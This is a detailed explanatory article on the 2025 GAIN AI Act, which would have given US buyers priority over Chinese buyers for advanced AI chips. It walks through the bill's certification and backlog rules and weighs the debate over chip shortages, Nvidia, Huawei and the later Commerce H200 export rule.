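# The GAIN AI Act and the 2025 Fight over Giving US Buyers Priority for AI Chips

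## What the GAIN AI Act would have required

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would have required US chipmakers to offer their advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Congress left it out of the final law that December after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare.

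AI chips are processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel, as training and running AI models requires. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers. Nvidia, the largest seller, and its US rival AMD design their chips and pay other firms, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Much of the dispute over the Act was about whether chips made for China displaced chips that American customers were waiting for.

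An export license is the government's permission for a particular sale abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods need a license for which destinations, and grants or refuses each application. For AI chips, it relies heavily on two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Performance density is TPP divided by the relevant chip area in square millimeters. BIS uses it to cover small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

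The United States had limited China's access to the strongest chips since October 2022, and Nvidia had designed a weaker model, the H20, to fit under the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales by requiring a license for them. In July it said it would issue the licenses. By September it was considering a similar step for Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation, according to MacKenzie in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that backed the Act. The administration had also rescinded the Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for licensing AI chips around the world, before companies had to start complying on May 15, according to CSIS in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*. The executive branch had made and unmade all of these rules by itself. The GAIN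 AI Act would have put a condition into statute that was unusual for an export control, because it depended on whether an American buyer was still waiting for chips.

### The priority rule, step by step

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed the rule on September 2, 2025, as amendment 3714 to the Senate's defense bill. The steps below follow the text of the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* printed in the Congressional Record.

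BIS would have had to require a license for every export of an "advanced integrated circuit", or of a product containing one, except to three of its country groups, which include most close US allies. For many other destinations, an ordinary license application would have been enough. But for exports to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, a category that includes China, or to a "country of concern", the seller would also have had to certify that it had given US buyers priority.

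Amendment 3714 defined a "country of concern" as one that, in the assessment of the Director of National Intelligence, hosts or intends to host a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. A sale to Malaysia, for example, would have needed a license but no certification, unless the Director had found such a facility there. The amendment's wording would not have put American buyers ahead of British and European ones, although Tom's Hardware reported in *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) that it would.

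Before selling chips to China, a seller would have had to publish a notice of the sale, including price and quantity, where US persons (a legal term that includes companies and universities) could see it, and then wait at least 15 business days. During that time, any US person could have asked to buy some or all of the chips on the published terms, and the seller would have had to give those requests priority over the Chinese order. BIS would have had 90 days from enactment to write the detailed regulations and set up an online portal for notices and requests, with a procedure for combining small requests until they matched the full lot.

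That is the right of first refusal, and it deals with a single batch of chips. The seller also had to certify three things that reach further into its business:

- It has no current backlog of requests from US persons for the chip or "a comparable circuit or product".
- It cannot foresee the export causing such a backlog, or reducing the production capacity that serves US buyers.
- It is not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms for the chip than it gives Americans.

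If the certification was missing, BIS had to deny the license. Amendment 3714 has no waiver, and it told BIS to set penalties for misrepresentation, so a company could not safely sign and hope for the best. (Commerce put a certification about US supply into a rule of its own in January 2026, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes.)

A chip counted as advanced if it met any one of these tests:

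- a TPP of at least 2,400 together with a performance density of at least 1.6;
- a TPP of at least 1,600 together with a performance density of at least 3.2;
- memory bandwidth (how fast data moves between the chip and its memory) of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, interconnect bandwidth (how fast it moves between chips) of at least 1,100, or at least 1,700 for the two added together.

A higher figure, 4,800, appears only in the amendment's opening "sense of Congress", which has no legal force. In it, Banks and Warren called for Commerce to refuse licenses for the most powerful chips, including those with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and to keep weaker chips from countries of concern while Americans were waiting for the same ones. The binding part of amendment 3714 does not ban exports of the most powerful chips. Sending one to China would have required the same certification as sending an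 H20, on top of any limits BIS already applied. Tom's Hardware, however, treated the 4,800 figure as an export ban and concluded that Nvidia could no longer sell its H100, with a TPP of about 16,000, to anyone abroad.

### A worked example

Suppose a chipmaker wants to sell 10,000 chips like the H20 to a Chinese cloud company, and US buyers ask for 6,000 of them.

The H20 qualifies as an advanced integrated circuit because of its memory bandwidth. It moves about 4,000 gigabytes per second to and from memory, nearly three times the 1,400 threshold. Its processing speed alone would not qualify it. Nvidia's published figure is 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. On a die of about 814 square millimeters, that gives a performance density of 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. The TPP and performance density tests repeat limits that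 BIS adopted in 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under them.

The chipmaker posts its notice and waits the 15 business days. It receives American requests for 6,000 chips at the posted price and fills them. So far the rule has done little more than delay the chipmaker's sales, since the Americans pay what the Chinese company would have paid. No American has requested the remaining 4,000 chips.

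To ship those 4,000 chips, the chipmaker still has to certify that it has no backlog. Suppose a university in Ohio is still waiting for 64 H200s it ordered, a stronger chip of the same generation. Amendment 3714 defines neither "backlog" nor "comparable". If BIS regards the H200 as comparable to the H20, the chipmaker cannot truthfully certify this, and BIS has to refuse the license for all 4,000 chips, even though the unfilled order is small and the university could have had H20s three weeks ago but didn't want them.

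The chip industry read the text in much the same way. In *SIA Letter re GAIN AI Act*, John Neuffer (2025), president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, told congressional leaders that demand from one US person could block a license, and that the normal months of production time for a made-to-order chip might count as backlog. He was lobbying against the provision, but the amendment's wording supports his reading, since it sets no minimum order size and makes no allowance for ordinary delivery times. BIS might have adopted a more forgiving standard in its regulations.

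The rule's effect would have depended almost entirely on how scarce chips were. A Chinese buyer would have faced a three-week delay if chips were plentiful. But if every comparable product had a waiting list, no seller could have made the certification, and the priority rule would have worked as a ban until the shortage ended. Banks and Warren appear to have intended this. Their sense of Congress asserts that Americans were already waiting "many months, if not longer" for the latest chips, and calls for export restrictions to last as long as the waits did.

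### The wording the Senate passed

The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of a substitute text for the whole defense bill rather than by adopting amendment 3714, which is absent from the floor amendments that the tracking site Bill Sponsor lists under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Roger Wicker, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, put forward the substitute at the start of September. The law firm Akin, in *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), located the provision on page 80 of his draft. The Senate agreed to the substitute on October 9, the day it passed the bill, and LegiScan's entry for the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) includes the GAIN AI Act among the titles in the passed version.

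Wicker's wording kept the right of first refusal and the tests for backlog and pricing, and added a certification that foreign entities would not use the exported chips to compete with US persons outside their home market. Tom's Hardware reported this condition in September, and the law firm Baker Botts still included it in *"America First" for AI Chips*, a summary written after the Senate vote. Neither amendment 3714 nor the later standalone bill contains the condition.

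This would have been hard for chipmakers to promise, because they have little control over what customers do with the chips in the years after a sale. A Chinese cloud company with any foreign customers is probably already competing with Amazon or Microsoft for them.

### The November bill

On November 6, while the House and Senate were still negotiating the defense bill, Banks and Warren introduced a revised standalone version with four co-sponsors, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), S. 3150. The revisions closely match the complaints in Neuffer's letter, though the letter may not have prompted them.

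He had objected that the license requirement would spread to more than 140 additional countries. S. 3150 confines it to countries of concern, which it defines more plainly as the countries in two BIS groups, covering arms embargoes and the most heavily sanctioned states, plus Hong Kong and Macau. *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (Brookings, 2025) puts the total at about two dozen. The new version was stricter in one respect. Amendment 3714 based the certification requirement on where the chips were going, so a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia would normally have escaped it. S. 3150 uses the headquarters of the buyer and of its ultimate parent company, so the same data center would have needed both the license and the certification.

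Neuffer had also warned that the rule would reach chips for gaming consoles. S. 3150 excludes any chip not designed or marketed for data centers. Its coverage of data-center chips is slightly broader, adding everything BIS already classifies as an advanced AI chip or a computer containing one, close equivalents of those products, and any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, regardless of density. Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, had used the same list in September in his proposed amendment to the House defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025). S. 3150 has no sense of Congress, so it drops the call to refuse exports of the strongest chips outright.

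The new definition of backlog changes the worked example most. The university's 64 H200s would now count only if the order was in writing, with a quantity, a price and a delivery time, and only if the chipmaker had missed or was going to miss a commercially standard delivery time. A "comparable" chip became one that relies on a substantially similar production process, infrastructure or supply. The H200 would very likely still qualify, since it and the H20 come from the same basic design. If the university's order is on schedule and the chipmaker can make the other certifications, the 4,000 chips can go to China, but if that order is running late, it alone is still enough to block them.

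Amendment 3714 would have required the seller to certify that it could not foresee a backlog, with no time limit on that forecast. S. 3150 limited the forecast to the 12 months after the export and to what the company could "reasonably foresee" from material information it had, including what it had told investors. If an executive at a company like Nvidia had told shareholders that next year's production was sold out, that statement would have been evidence against the company's certification.

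To keep their priority over the Chinese customer, US buyers would also have had to take "material steps" toward completing the purchase within 15 business days of requesting the chips. BIS would have specified when a seller could go ahead with the Chinese sale despite a US request that was slow or not in good faith. Neuffer had feared that anyone could hold up a sale indefinitely just by signaling interest.

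S. 3150, the November bill, also protects commercial secrets. Amendment 3714 would have made the seller publish the price and quantity of a pending deal, but under S. 3150 the certification rules do not compel anyone to publicly disclose customer names, contract terms, delivery schedules or prices. An American buyer can hardly match an offer without knowing its price, and the sponsors left BIS to work out what the notice should contain. The House companion, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, had introduced on October 31, is otherwise very similar but lacks this protection for commercial secrets. It gives preference to US persons who buy on the terms offered.

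The largest addition would have loosened export controls. Both November-era bills would have created a category of "trusted United States persons", who could send advanced chips to any country except the countries of concern without certain licenses that BIS otherwise requires, as long as they kept ownership and control once the chips were running. The obvious candidates were the large US cloud companies, which operate data centers around the world and then needed licenses to put advanced chips in places such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

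To qualify, a company would have had to maintain physical and cyber security against diversion of the chips, keep at least half of its total computing power in the United States, and submit to annual audits or attestations. Entities based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of the company. The Senate bill added a preference for companies that buy from factories supporting the revival of US chipmaking. A cloud company that met these terms would have had priority over Chinese customers when buying chips and faced fewer licensing requirements when installing them abroad.

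## The case for putting US buyers first

Banks and Warren based the GAIN AI Act on the claim that chips for China were taking up production capacity that would otherwise serve Americans, leaving American buyers without chips. The claim appears in the sense of Congress that opens amendment 3714 in the Congressional Record. The senators had mostly small buyers in mind. In *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*, Warren said the vote would keep startups and small businesses from having to "wait in line behind China's tech giants", and the sense of Congress also mentions universities.

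The longest statement of the case is a letter that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative economic think tank, sent to Senate leaders on September 9 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). They argued that startups, universities and AI labs need a steady supply of chips to build new models, and that supply was tight because the industry had too little capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Some analysts expected that bottleneck to last through 2028. Chips for China go through the same packaging lines and need the same scarce memory and substrates (the base that connects a chip to its circuit board). Carson and Cass concluded that more sales to China would leave fewer chips for American companies whenever demand peaked.

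They added a national security argument. Advanced chips have both commercial and military uses, and during a shortage, selling one to China increases Chinese computing power and leaves less for the United States. In the statement MacKenzie published for the group that month, Carson said that every advanced chip sold abroad is one the United States cannot use. That reasoning applies equally to a chip sold to Britain, so the security argument is needed to explain why the rule singled out China and other countries of concern.

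### A queue that could work as a ban

As Carson and Cass described the rule, American buyers would go first, and Chinese companies could still buy whatever the Americans passed up. Nvidia denied that chips were scarce. If Nvidia was right, Carson and Cass wrote, it could easily fill every American order and then sell to China, so the bill would cost it little.

That answer fits the November bill better than amendment 3714, under which ordinary production time might have counted as backlog. Carson and Cass also wrote that the Act placed no restrictions on exports to partners and allies. This was true of the certification, but they overlooked the amendment's wider license requirement.

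In a long shortage, giving US buyers priority would still have amounted to an export ban, and Banks was open about this. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* reported that he said on Steve Bannon's podcast that the amendment "says you can't export American-made chips to China" while there is a backlog at home. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) likewise described the Act as an effective bar on such sales, with an "America first" framing to appeal to the Trump administration.

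The framing helped bring together senators who seldom agree. The Office of Senator Jim Banks, in *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act* (2025), listed Democrats Warren, Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons and Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick as co-sponsors of the November bill. Cotton, one of the Senate's leading China hawks, presumably liked that fewer chips would go to China. Warren has argued for years that large technology companies have too much power, and the Act let her side with small customers against the most valuable company in the world. Republicans could also support giving US buyers priority without openly opposing Trump, who had just agreed to H20 sales.

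But the Act would have done less for small customers than Warren's statement implies. It would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones without changing the order among the Americans. If Nvidia had posted a notice for 10,000 chips, Microsoft could have asked for all of them. A startup at the back of the line would have stayed there unless BIS had written its regulations to help small buyers.

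### The companies that backed it

Microsoft publicly backed the Act, according to a Wall Street Journal report of November 13, 2025, which Reuters summarized in *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). Officials at Amazon's cloud unit had reportedly told Senate staff in private that they supported it too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also reportedly supported it. The Journal attributes Anthropic's support to unnamed people in the passages that Chip Briefing's *Daily* reprinted. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and none of the three companies confirmed it to the news agency. Meta and Google had taken no position.

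Anthropic's later conduct makes the report easy to believe. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Warren and Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. Warren then announced that she and Banks would introduce a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress some power to block chip exports to adversaries, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). In September Anthropic quit the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. The association had asked Congress to remove the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other chip-control bills, all of which Anthropic supports, from the next NDAA, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

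All three companies had commercial reasons to like the GAIN AI Act. Microsoft and Amazon are among Nvidia's biggest customers and would have had first claim on chips meant for China. The exemption for trusted US companies may have mattered to them even more. In February 2025 they joined Nvidia in urging the administration to rethink limits on chip exports to countries such as Israel and Saudi Arabia, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia Urge Trump to Revise Chip Export Curbs* (2025). Microsoft's own post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, objected to caps on chips for fast-growing markets while supporting efforts to keep advanced AI technology from adversaries.

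The November bill offered Microsoft both things. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) reported that Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic favored the exemption, which would have made it easier for them to operate abroad. The Journal's story appeared a week after Banks and Warren added the exemption to the Senate bill.

Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, who would have had fewer chips under the Act. It also runs its models on Amazon and Google chips as well as Nvidia's, so it had less to lose by annoying Nvidia. Other AI companies may have kept quiet because they feared annoying it. No leading AI company had published a formal statement on the Act when MacKenzie said in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* that Nvidia "can move you to the back of the line". He was explaining why his own side had so few corporate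 allies, so his account deserves some skepticism. But Huang has always closely watched how Nvidia divides its chips among cloud customers, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, so a buyer could reasonably worry about being moved back.

The companies' support is weak evidence of a shortage, because a cloud company would want priority access to Nvidia's chips, and easier licensing, whether or not Chinese orders were delaying its own.

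### Were American buyers short of chips because of China?

The supporters' favorite evidence came from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Carson and Cass wrote that he said "Everything's sold out" on an earnings call in August 2025, but they had trimmed the quotation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says its H100/H200 GPUs are not sold out* (2025) quotes the remark at length, beginning with "The buzz is". Huang added that large cloud companies were renting capacity from one another and that AI startups were scrambling to get some.

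Nvidia posted a correction on X on September 2, reproduced in TheFly's *Nvidia says rumors of sold out chips categorically false*. It said its cloud partners could rent out every H100 and H200 they had online, but that it still had "more than enough H100/H200 to satisfy every order without delay". It also denied that H20 sales had reduced the supply of its other products. A spokesperson made a broader claim, quoted in Gizmodo's *Nvidia Hates the GAIN AI Act*: "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world." CSIS cited that sentence when it called the shortage a nonexistent problem, but a seller's own statement is weak evidence for that.

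Huang's remark and the correction can both be true, although Tom's Hardware thought otherwise. A cloud company rents out chips that are already running in a data center, and customers can take all of them while new chips sit in a warehouse until a building and a power supply are ready. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, drew the same distinction, according to Transformer, and suggested that waits of several months may be normal for advanced chips.

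In its correction, however, Nvidia promised prompt delivery only of the H100 and H200, which were by then a generation old. It claimed only that H20 sales had not reduced the supply of Blackwell chips. The post could have been accurate even if American companies faced long waits for Blackwell.

Figures on waiting times are scarce. Carson and Cass wrote that in late 2024 customers had booked Blackwell production about 12 months ahead. That figure, the only waiting time in their letter, was almost a year old when they sent it and described a product that had just gone on sale. They named no startup or university that had lost an order to a Chinese buyer.

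The timing also counts against the claim that exports kept American buyers waiting. In late August, four months after the government stopped H20 sales, Nvidia said in a filing that it had not yet shipped any H20s under its new licenses, according to Capital Brief's *Nvidia beats earnings, launches US$60b buyback but shares fall*. Licensed H20 shipments to China therefore did not cause that summer's delays, though earlier production for China could have contributed.

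The expected H20 sales were also not very large compared with the rest of Nvidia's business. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said Nvidia might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter if the politics allowed. Growth figures in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) imply that Nvidia's total revenue was about $47 billion in the quarter just ended, so the H20 would have made up roughly a tenth of sales at most. Its share of factory capacity could have been higher because it was cheaper than Nvidia's other chips.

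Carson and Cass also pointed to smuggling. Investigators had reported that at least $1 billion worth of high-end Nvidia chips reached China illegally within three months. This smuggling did reduce the supply for other buyers, but the priority rule would not have applied to those chips because smugglers do not apply for export licenses.

### Competition for factory capacity

The supporters' argument is stronger for future production. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, told Transformer that chips for the United States and China are made from the same components in the same factories, so Nvidia could in theory make more Blackwells in place of H20s. Gregory Allen, a senior adviser at CSIS, which also published the critique of the Act, said that since 2022 customers had wanted many more Nvidia chips than TSMC could make, so any chip sold to China would have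 left another customer without one.

Allen's argument holds only if production capacity limits the supply of chips. If it does, Nvidia's denial can be true of H20s already in a warehouse, which nobody can turn into Blackwells, but it is hard to see how it could be true of new H20s. Nvidia's post contains no production figures that would settle the question.

A larger test came in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Reuters' *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025) reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million of the chips for 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. At the reported price of about $27,000 each, the orders were worth some $54 billion. Nvidia asked TSMC to make more and told Reuters that licensed sales to China would have "no impact" on its ability to supply American customers.

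The research firm TechInsights disagreed, writing in *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) that new Chinese demand would compete directly with existing customers and might let Nvidia raise its prices. Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, made a more specific complaint in a January 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary. The H200 and Nvidia's top Blackwell chips both use a type of stacked memory called HBM3E, and all three leading memory makers expected the memory shortage to last through 2026. Chinese orders beyond Nvidia's stock would therefore use memory that an American order could have used. The overlap is less exact for the original H20, which had an older grade of memory.

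Commerce addressed this possibility in the rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule requires an exporter to certify that its sales to China will not delay any American order beyond normal lead times or divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. It also limits shipments of a chip to China to half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.

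The best evidence that Chinese and American orders compete for capacity came in March 2026. Nvidia stopped making H200s for China and moved the TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin, its next generation of chips, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Standard's *Nvidia halts China-bound H200 output*. If TSMC could make that switch, H200s for China had been taking up capacity that Rubin chips could use. The report cited two unnamed people, and neither Nvidia nor TSMC immediately responded to requests for comment. American customers benefited partly by luck, because Beijing had restricted Chinese companies from buying the H200, according to Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026).

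Even so, the general shortage continued. In late August 2026 Huang said that Nvidia needed "a lot more" supply, and the company indicated that production could fall about $100 billion short of demand in 2027, according to Martin. Nvidia had reportedly stopped making H200s for China five months earlier, so Chinese orders for that chip can hardly explain the gap. But if Beijing had allowed $54 billion worth of purchases, those orders could have made the shortage much worse.

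Nvidia has been paying to ease the bottlenecks that Carson and Cass described. In October 2026 it announced billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts, as Uko (2026) reported in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*. The new supply is due between 2027 and 2028.

Any priority for US buyers may take effect in a different market. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply by late November 2026, with sellers holding unsold Nvidia servers and rental rates falling. That is hard to reconcile with a $100 billion shortfall, unless buyers are still competing for the newest systems while older ones go unsold.

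## The case against the rule

Carson and Cass had argued that if Nvidia really had plenty of chips, the priority rule would hurt it little. The best reply is that the rule could do damage even when no American buyer was waiting, because it would make every sale to China slower and less certain. Opponents added that Chinese customers would switch to Huawei, which makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips.

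### Doubts about the shortage

In September 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson described the bill as "trying to solve a problem that does not exist" and predicted that it would restrict competition worldwide in any industry that uses mainstream computing chips. Banks took the opposition as a bad sign, asking "Why would Nvidia be opposed to that?" in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sen. Banks ‘Very Suspicious’ Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales*. But a company can oppose a rule that causes delays and legal risk even when no customer is waiting for chips, so Nvidia's opposition is poor evidence of a shortage.

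The think tanks that criticized the Act cited people who were not selling the chips. CSIS quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July 2025 that the country had "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. Brookings argued that electricity was becoming a tighter limit than chip supply, and cited two earnings calls from that October. Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, said that "maybe the bottleneck is power", and Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said her company had been short of space or power, not chips.

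Customers have an incentive to complain about slow deliveries, so these remarks are stronger evidence than Nvidia's own denial. But they come from two of Nvidia's largest buyers, so they are weak evidence about startups or universities. Jassy also said that chips might later become the bottleneck. By August 2026 they apparently had, since Nvidia then expected to fall far short of the following year's demand.

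Other critics thought the Act had the wrong purpose. CSIS and Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) called it protectionist. CSIS pointed out that export controls began as a way to keep the most advanced chips from China, while the Act would also have applied to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. CSIS overstated this when it described such chips as "not otherwise restricted" for Chinese users, since one of them, the H20, had needed a license since April.

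"Protectionism" is also an odd word for the Act, because it usually means shielding domestic producers from foreign competitors, and the Act would have helped American chip buyers at the expense of American chip sellers. The administration that opposed the Act had no general objection to managing the chip trade. In August 2025 alone, as Reason noted, the administration had tied export licenses to a 15 percent cut of the revenue and negotiated a 10 percent stake in Intel.

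### Whether a seller could have signed

Neuffer, writing for the chip industry, called the certification "virtually impossible" to make. The November bill addressed much of his complaint by defining backlog more narrowly, based on standard delivery times. In a critique published on December 3, Brookings said the new wording was still too vague. Officials might disagree with a cautious company about what delivery time is standard. A chipmaker also depends on outside factories, so a backlog could develop for reasons beyond its control, and officials might later decide that it should have foreseen the problem.

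The November bill partly addresses this by basing its standard for a seller's forecast on what the seller could reasonably foresee, so an earthquake in Taiwan should not make an honest certification false. But the earthquake would still hold up the next license, because the seller would by then have a backlog, and one late American order would be enough to block a sale. Banks and Warren never fixed this problem, which is the industry's most convincing objection to the text.

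Brookings also worried about prices. A Chinese company might spend weeks negotiating a purchase and then lose the chips to an American buyer at the last minute. Knowing this, it would presumably offer less or buy from someone else. Public notices would make things worse by showing foreign chipmakers what their American rivals were charging. Neuffer warned that publishing this information could also raise antitrust problems.

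The Senate's November bill mostly met the objection about disclosure by protecting commercial secrets, a provision Brookings did not mention. The House companion lacked this protection, so a final text might not have included it. Both bills left the risk of losing a deal at the last minute, but that risk would have weakened Nvidia's bargaining position only if Chinese buyers had good alternatives. By late October 2026, Chinese buyers were paying about three times the previous year's price for H200 servers, according to one person quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story.

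The rule's scope also drew complaints. Neuffer said it would freeze performance thresholds that were already out of date and cover some chips that few Americans wanted. According to LegisLetter's *H.R. 5885*, the House bill would have let BIS add new technical parameters, but only starting 24 months after enactment. A chip with low American demand would still have been restricted from export if a comparable chip had a backlog.

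### Delay and lost revenue

Nvidia compared the amendment to the Diffusion Rule, MeriTalk reported. That rule would have kept at least half of US companies' AI chip production for domestic users. CSIS made the same comparison and thought the Act would revive that kind of control through the right of first refusal. It warned that licensing paperwork could slow deliveries to American customers as well as foreign ones. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had called excessive bureaucratic delays "a gift for Huawei" because it would fill orders while American companies were still doing paperwork.

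This objection was strongest against amendment 3714, which required licenses for a much wider range of sales. The November bill limited the requirement to countries of concern, where sales of the strongest chips already needed a license, so the extra paperwork seems unlikely to have slowed Nvidia's deliveries to US customers. Buyers in countries such as Brazil or Indonesia might still have wondered whether Congress would put Americans ahead of them next, and Neuffer warned that customers could turn to foreign suppliers if American ones looked unreliable.

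Opponents also said the Act would cost chipmakers money they needed for research. Neuffer wrote that foreign sales pay for research and new equipment in the United States. CSIS added that earlier controls had already made engineers spend time designing less capable chips for foreign markets, which it called "innovation in reverse".

The rule would have cost Nvidia little revenue in a severe shortage, because American customers would have bought the chips that Chinese customers could not. Nvidia would have lost more in a milder shortage, when a few late American orders would have held up large Chinese orders that no other buyer would replace.

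Nvidia's sales to China have been modest by its standards. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned in November 2026, said that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-center products from the H200's generation in the quarter ending October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That is about 5 percent of Nvidia's total revenue in a single quarter of mid-2025, and the company has grown since. But Chinese companies would have bought far more if the US and Chinese governments had let them.

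### Huawei and the Chinese market

The two sides disagreed most about what China would do without American chips. Sacks judged export controls by their effect on American market share. CSIS quotes him asking "What maximizes our global market share?" and warning that developing countries could end up running Chinese AI models on Huawei equipment. According to Akin, he wrote on X in September 2025 that China was rapidly reducing its reliance on US chips, and that the United States risked losing the AI race to Huawei unless it let American companies sell more widely.

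Opponents argue that developers who have built on the software that comes with one company's chips are slow to leave it, so every sale to a Chinese company keeps its engineers working on an American system and denies Huawei a customer. CSIS warned in 2023 that controls could lead to "designing out", in which other countries develop products that contain no American technology and so fall outside US export rules.

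Supporters of controls thought that computing power mattered more. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reported that lawmakers and expert witnesses at a House hearing in January 2026 doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned that American chips would help it. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that China would probably win the race if Nvidia could sell to it freely. In April, he and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said in that committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026) that controls had strengthened America's advantage. They had just come from a classified briefing, so outsiders cannot check the basis for their claim.

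Sacks was right that Chinese chipmakers were growing fast. In the first half of 2026 Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments. Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent to 678,000. Huang said in an interview that Nvidia had held about 95 percent of the market before the controls (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026).

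Chinese suppliers replaced fewer of Nvidia's chips than the market shares suggest. The 44 percent drop to 678,000 implies that Nvidia shipped roughly 1.2 million chips in the first half of 2025. Its shipments therefore fell by more than 500,000, while Huawei's rose by about half that number. Other Chinese suppliers made up some of the rest. IDC also counts every chip equally, though some are far more powerful than others. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, found that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models even as Chinese suppliers' share of their home market passed half.

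The prices that Chinese companies will pay are probably better evidence than shipment counts. By the end of October 2026, an H200 server with eight chips cost more than 6 million yuan (around $850,000) in mainland China, and servers with smuggled or otherwise unofficial Blackwell chips sold for more than 20 million. Companies would not pay that much if Huawei sold something just as good. Limiting American sales seems to hold Chinese developers back for now, even though it gives Huawei more customers. Sacks's fear of a world running on Huawei also looks premature, since China cannot meet its own demand and has few good chips to spare for export.

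Supporters want to answer Huawei's growth by also restricting the machines that make chips. Mast's committee approved a bill to do this, the MATCH Act, in April 2026, and he argued that China probably could not make its own advanced chips "for years to come" without foreign equipment, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

Beijing's behavior is the biggest problem for Sacks's argument. He assumed that China would keep buying American chips if Washington allowed it. Washington did, but in January 2026 Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing H200s while officials told companies to buy them only if necessary, as Mayer Brown noted. By July officials were reportedly willing to approve limited purchases for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total, but wanted companies to run those models on Chinese processors.

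Huang's defenders can reply that the controls came first, and that Beijing might never have turned so hard toward its own chips if Nvidia had been able to keep selling. They may be right, but the GAIN AI Act would have come in late 2025, after three years of controls, and by 2026 permission to sell was clearly not enough to win the market back.

### Commerce tries a supply certification

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the terms on January 15, 2026. They included promises about American supply that look much like those in the GAIN AI Act, although the administration had opposed the Act. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would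 strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

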